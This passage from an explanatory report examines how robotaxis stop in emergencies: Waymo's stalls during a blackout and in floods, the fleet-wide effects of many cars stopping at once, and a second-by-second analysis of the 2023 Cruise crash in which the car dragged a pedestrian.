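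These numbers are invented, but the mechanism fits the timeline, in which the cars coped for hours before problems developed. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and that it is now adapting them to the size of its fleet. When few cars ask for help, a small staff can answer them. As the fleet grows, the company needs either more staff or fewer requests. In the model, preventing the backlog would take about 73 workers.

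Smith also questions whether the cars that waited at junctions meet the definition of "level 4" automation, which does not rely on a human to take over. A car does if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits. If it pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not, he argues, "level 3" may be the better label. The difference matters for safety because a car that is only waiting for permission may never start looking for a place to pull over.

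### The software change

Waymo chose to reduce the cars' requests to remote staff about dark traffic signals. Its staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context at those signals. Product director Chinmay Jain said at a city hearing in March 2026 that in a regional outage the cars would not need to contact remote staff about them (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). An internal alert also warns the company when such requests suddenly increase, so that it can respond sooner.

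In effect, Waymo changed what triggers a stop but not the stop itself. This should prevent many unnecessary waits, but a car that no longer requests confirmation from remote staff must predict on its own whether a crossing driver will give way. If its uncertainty was justified, the change replaces a delay with a possible collision. How beneficial the change is depends on how often remote staff used to answer "wait".

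The fix also relies on someone noticing the outage and marking the right area. An earthquake could cut the cars' connection as well as the power, leaving them with neither the regional warning nor remote advice. In that case, a fallback that needs no connection, such as pulling over out of the way, would still matter.

### One event, hundreds of stopped cars

Designers usually judge a stop one car at a time. Kröger and Brettin cite earlier work in which the acceptability of a stop depends on how often cars stop, how risky the position is and how readily someone can resolve the stop. In a blackout, stops become more frequent and last longer, so a position that is acceptable for half a minute on a normal day may be unacceptable.

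Ordinary breakdowns are mostly independent, so in a large fleet they average out. If each of 829 cars had a 1% chance of being stalled at a given moment, about eight would be stalled on average, and the chance of 20 or more would be below 1 in 2,000. A blackout affects all the cars at once. If it raised each car's chance of being stalled to 30%, about 250 would be stopped in the street.

The damage can grow much faster than the number of stopped cars. Suppose an ambulance has three possible routes to a patient, and stalled cars block each one independently with a probability of 1%. All three are blocked one time in a million. If the probability rises to 30%, all three are blocked 2.7% of the time, so a 30-fold increase in the chance of blocking each route makes the ambulance 27,000 times as likely to have no way through. A safety test that places one stopped car on an otherwise normal street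 would miss this effect.

Stopped robotaxis can also trap one another, as some did during the blackout. Smith points out that staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is hard if the software treats each car separately. Pulling over instead of stopping in the lane helps only if there is room, and Kröger and Brettin warn that a shoulder may not fit several vehicles.

Robotaxis have also stopped in traffic outside San Francisco. At least a hundred cars run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped abruptly in mid-traffic, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* quotes Koopman as saying, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem." Human drivers caught in the same blackout or storm respond in different ways, but cars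 that run the same software are likely to make the same decision at the same time.

A fleet therefore needs limits that no single car can enforce. The operator could keep cars out of an area where the remote staff are already overloaded, or forbid robotaxis to wait on certain streets so that emergency vehicles can use them. It could also recall cars gradually while traffic is still moving. These measures require the operator to plan for the whole fleet when individual cars have stopped planning their trips.

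### The floods of November 2026

The change for dark signals dealt with one cause of mass stopping, but another appeared eleven months later. On the morning of 18 November 2026, a storm flooded two lanes of Oak Street in San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Several Waymo cars were apparently stalled on the street.

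Elsewhere in the city, a passenger reported that he had been in a Waymo for an hour and a half. The car had pulled over more than ten times, and he could no longer reach support staff. He guessed that too many people were calling. If he was right, remote help was again scarce when many cars needed it. The repeated stops resemble the switching between modes that hysteresis is meant to prevent, though the car may have kept stopping because it met one flooded street after another.

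Several Waymo cars caused traffic jams, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). Waymo suspended service for the rest of the day.

Driving on could also have been dangerous. That same morning, firefighters rescued two people from cars stranded in floodwater elsewhere in the city. In April, an unoccupied Waymo had entered a flooded lane in San Antonio and the water swept it into a creek. The company then recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software might keep driving after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. A more sensitive trigger for stopping would help in cases like San Antonio, where the car should have stopped. It would not help on Oak Street, where the car stopped in a bad place and needed a way to back off or use the lane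 that was still passable.

Roadworks have exposed the same weakness. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, after incidents that included three of its cars entering an active construction closure. Waymo said the incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Stopping in a live freeway lane instead might have put the cars in greater danger, so detecting a closure helps only if they do it early enough to leave the road.

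Before the next storm, Waymo paused its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on 23 November because of forecasts of heavy rain and very high tides, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported. Cars that stay in the depot can't block a street, and the decision needed no remote advice. People using a forecast looked days ahead, whereas a car at the edge of the water can do little but stop. The drawback is that nobody gets a ride, even on streets that stay dry.

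### Cones on the bonnet

In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco placed traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis. The cars stopped and generally stayed put until someone removed the cones. The protesters could trigger the fallback mode deliberately, without special equipment or knowledge of the software.

A deliberately triggered stop differs from an ordinary false alarm because the person who causes it can choose the time and place. Someone who wants to rob a passenger or block a fire station would choose a place where stopping does the most harm. A detector that raises few false alarms in normal driving may therefore offer no protection against people who know what it reacts to. Holtman's short-horizon agent has the same weakness.

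Programming the cars to ignore cones would be a poor defence, because real cones protect road workers. A rule that distinguishes a cone on the road from one on the car might be better, but a protester can also stand in front of the car, and it has to stop for a person. An attacker still gains less from each false alarm if the car can pull aside and remote staff can release it quickly.

Each cone also stops only one car, so stopping a hundred cars takes a hundred cones and many people. Tools that control a whole fleet have no such limit. If an outsider could forge the message that marks a region as having lost power, they might change how every car there treats traffic lights. Fleet operators need such messages to handle real outages, so they have to secure them at least as carefully as the controls of a single car.

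### What the records count

Public records contain mostly the stops that annoyed or endangered someone. A car that pulls over for a faulty sensor, waits in an empty side street and drives on does not make the news. If 990 of 1,000 stops were harmless and newspapers reported only the other ten, their readers would see only bad stops.

Company data could correct this, but the available figures also have gaps. Waymo at first treated its stoppage numbers for the blackout as confidential, then released them voluntarily while reserving the right to keep its regular reports confidential. The count leaves out a car that blocks a junction for 100 seconds but can include one that waits behind other traffic for three minutes. Waymo also notes that only expert review of each stop could establish whether the car needed help. According to SFCTA, company representatives at the March hearing declined to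 say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators there were per car.

The count of 1,593 stops also doesn't give a rate. Calculating how much more common the blackout made stops would require the number of stops on an ordinary Saturday and the distance driven on both days. Comparing robotaxis with human drivers would require the same figures for human drivers, but nobody logs all of people's two-minute stops.

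Crash statistics are much more favourable to the fleet. Government Technology (2026) reports that Waymo's system has significantly fewer accidents involving injuries, deaths and airbag deployments than human drivers do. By the time of the blackout, the company's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver, enough for informative comparisons of common kinds of crash. But crash rates omit harm caused by blocked streets, such as harm to a patient whose ambulance arrives 40 minutes late. The statistics also cover everything the cars do, so they cannot show how much of the advantage comes from stopping rather than from ordinary careful driving.

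We can't judge whether the stops did more good than harm without knowing how many collisions they prevented. If one in a thousand of the blackout's 1,593 stops prevented a collision, the fallback prevented one or two that evening, while cars hindered at least three emergency responses. If one in ten did, it prevented about 160. The answers Waymo's remote staff gave to cars stopped at dark signals would narrow the range, because if staff nearly always told the car to go, most of the waiting achieved nothing.

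## Case report: the Cruise pedestrian-dragging crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries. The robotaxi was run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. Fleet records count stops but rarely include the reasons for them, whereas investigators reconstructed this crash to within fractions of a second.

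Most of the evidence comes from a filing by Cruise (2024), which contains an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) merges their separate timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and recommends assuming that both investigations, which Cruise commissioned, present the company as favourably as possible. Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that the redactions in the technical analysis hide even the number of cameras on the car.

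### The crash second by second

The empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman started to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

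The times below are relative to the moment when the Cruise car hit her.

| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crossing; the Cruise car is accelerating through 5.5 mph |
| −4.8 | The car's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.41 | The car's software predicts a collision |
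| −0.25 | The software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a standstill |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car, which is already moving |
| 5.8 | The software enters a degraded mode |
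| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The second movement dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

The car's emergency responses were to brake hard, try to pull over, and stop when its wheels slipped. It never responded to danger by continuing its trip with a shorter planning horizon, so the crash does not directly test that design. But it does show what else can go wrong in an emergency and whether a different horizon would have helped.

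### Hard braking

To brake for an object in its lane, a car needs to predict only a second or two ahead, and the Cruise car's braking rule was sound. The software was no longer tracking the woman reliably, but it detected something in the space ahead and treated it as a possible pedestrian.

But the car braked too late. Exponent calculated that it could have avoided the pedestrian by starting to brake at −0.78 s. It sent the command about half a second later and had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her. When the software predicted the collision, she was about 3.5 m away. A car at 19 mph needs about 3.7 m to stop even if it brakes at 9.8 m/s², which is close to the limit for ordinary tyres.

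A shorter planning horizon would not have made the car brake sooner, because the delay was in detecting the obstacle. More sensitive detection might have. But Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, notes that designers have to weigh faster reactions against "phantom braking", or braking for an obstacle that isn't there.

The Cruise car's software was already predicting where the woman and the Nissan would go, and 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, those predictions pointed to a collision between her and the Nissan. But the software checked their paths only for conflicts with its own route, not with each other, and a longer planning horizon would not have corrected that omission.

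If the car had braked at 5 m/s² when the Nissan hit the woman, it would have stopped in about 6 m, roughly 17 m short of where it hit her. Exponent nevertheless concludes in its summary that the second collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the car had reacted to the first. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's finding that braking two seconds later would have been enough to avoid the second collision.

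The car had also accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane. Its software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time, but the acceleration left the car less time to react when she ended up back in its path. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crossing.

### The pullover

After a collision, Cruise's software chose among prepared responses according to the type of object, the point of impact on the car and the estimated severity. In this crash, the software registered a side impact, so the car tried to pull over in the outermost lane. The car would have made an emergency stop if the software had registered a frontal impact.

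The software estimated where the impact occurred from its tracking of nearby objects just before contact. This tracking relied on lidars (laser sensors), but the car's body hid most of the woman from them. They detected only one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car.

A second error also led the car to move. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the position as a place to stop. Correcting either error would probably have kept the car where it was.

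Koopman describes the car as behaving as if it had forgotten the pedestrian, but Exponent's account suggests a more specific mistake. The software in effect registered that the car had hit a person but was wrong about where she was. Its failure to recognise the woman made no difference, because it treated anything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian when choosing how to respond to a collision.

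The car had other evidence of her position. Its anti-lock brakes activated when a front wheel ran over her, and a side camera showed her feet and lower legs until the car came to rest. The software briefly detected her legs but did not identify or track them. Exponent accepts that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how little the planning horizon mattered here. Suppose a blocked lane costs 1 per second for ten minutes, and moving the car ends that cost from the next second onward. If someone is under the car, moving also causes a harm of 10,000 in the next second. Let p be the probability that someone is there. The car should then stay still if p is above

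1% at γ = 0.99

0.02% at γ = 0.5.

The car with the shorter horizon is more cautious, because the harm is immediate and the benefit of clearing the lane builds up slowly. But the horizon changes the decision only if p is between 0.02% and 1%. A car that has just hit a person and lost track of her should estimate p at far above 1%, and it would then stay still at either horizon. Cruise's software acted as if p were zero, which would make a car move at any horizon.

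The car asked remote staff for guidance but moved off 0.05 seconds after stopping, without waiting for an answer. One staff member later recalled seeing the woman on the bonnet and hearing the bumps, and another recalled that the car was already pulling over. The AESOP drone has to keep landing sites within reach while it waits for its language model to respond, but this car could have kept its options available by standing still.

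Koopman argues that waiting for the remote staff could have prevented the dragging. He suspects that Cruise made its cars move quickly because of public criticism of robotaxis that blocked traffic, though the published analysis does not give this reason. Waiting would have helped only if the staff had judged the scene correctly. Cruise's incident team at first classified the crash as minor, based on information from the remote staff.

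### The stop after the wheels slipped

A check on the car's own motion ended the dragging. As the woman's body held back the car, the left rear wheel's rotation differed more and more from the other wheels'. At 5.8 seconds, this difference put the software into a degraded mode that Cruise had designed for malfunctioning cars, but the software never identified the woman as the cause.

Without that stop, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m), so a check designed for another purpose may have spared her as much as 80 feet of dragging. The check worked despite the software's mistake about her position because it depended only on a difference between the wheels. The first section described a similar trigger, which responds when a robot's measured state differs from its predicted state.

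A faster trigger might have improved this response, but planning further ahead would not have. The front wheel spun two seconds before the software entered the degraded mode, and the car took another three seconds to stop. Exponent describes the stop as "immediate", but Koopman finds that this mode stops a car gradually, which fits the timing better.

A designer could make the car stop as soon as a wheel spins in the first minute after a collision. Limiting the rule to that minute would avoid most of the false alarms that icy roads would cause if it applied all the time.

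### The recall

On 2 November 2023, Cruise recalled the driverless software in all 950 affected cars. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that with the new software, the car would have remained stationary after the October collision. *GM's Cruise self-driving unit is recalling all its cars to update software* (Krisher, 2023) reports that Cruise said its cars would also remain stationary in similar cases.

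The change makes the car stop after a type of collision that could previously trigger a pullover. It does not necessarily make the software better at detecting a person under the car, and the recall report does not explain how the software recognises a similar collision. If the software still relies on locating the impact correctly, an error in another type of collision could again make the car move.

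Staying still is a good rule on a city street. Emergency responders reached the woman within about eight minutes and asked the remote staff to keep the car in place while they freed her. But a car that stays still depends on other people to get help. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the crash.

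### When staying still is dangerous

Suppose a robotaxi hits someone on a level crossing, trapping them underneath, and a train will arrive in 40 seconds. The car may drag the person if it moves, but if it stays there, the train may kill them and any passengers who cannot get out.

The car can wait 24 seconds before deciding whether to move if it needs 6 seconds to clear the tracks and keeps 10 seconds in reserve. During the wait, remote staff can examine the camera images and try to have the train stopped. In San Francisco, the staff connected within 5 seconds. If they can establish that nobody is under the car, it should leave the tracks. If someone is trapped and nobody can stop the train, moving may be less harmful than staying.

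Koopman recommends that a car not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath it. This rule would have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, but it would also require a car with a blocked camera on the level crossing to stay in the path of the train.

The planning horizon matters much more in this case, because a car that plans only two seconds ahead would respond to the train too late to clear the tracks. Even with a longer horizon, the car would still need a good estimate of whether someone was underneath it.

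Fire requires a similar judgement. If the car's own battery is burning, driving away does not remove the danger, and passengers need the car to stay still so they can get out. If a neighbouring vehicle is burning, moving away could protect everyone, provided nobody is under the car.

Cruise's designers had already recognised that the right place to stop depends on the situation. In one degraded mode, the car was meant to steer out of high-risk areas such as junctions before stopping, but in the most severe mode it was meant to stop in its lane. A rule to stay still after a collision needs a defined priority over the instruction to leave high-risk areas, because a collision can happen in a junction.

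### How much one crash can establish

This crash shows that a car can detect a collision, choose a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk, and cause further injury because it has misjudged where the person is. Pulling over is therefore not always safer than staying still.

A single crash cannot establish how often such crashes happen. Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company's cars had driven a little over 5 million miles by October 2023. Even if they had all used the same software on similar roads, one such crash in 5 million miles would be statistically compatible with a true rate from one per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million.

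Cruise's chief executive called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". Koopman replies that a rare event can still be an unacceptable risk if the harm is severe. Road deaths are also rare enough that safety researchers commonly count them per 100 million miles.

According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary of the US road safety regulator's investigation, Cruise identified 1,113 reports involving a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of those were collisions, and three caused injuries. The summary does not give the number of cars that chose the wrong response afterwards, so this larger set of incidents does not settle the question either.

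Official crash reports can also omit the relevant facts. Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA about the October crash did not mention that the car had moved again and dragged the woman, so someone counting such cases from those reports would have missed this one.

Cruise has since ceased operations, and none of its automated driving systems remain on public roads, so there will be no further driving data on how often the new software keeps a car still when it should move.
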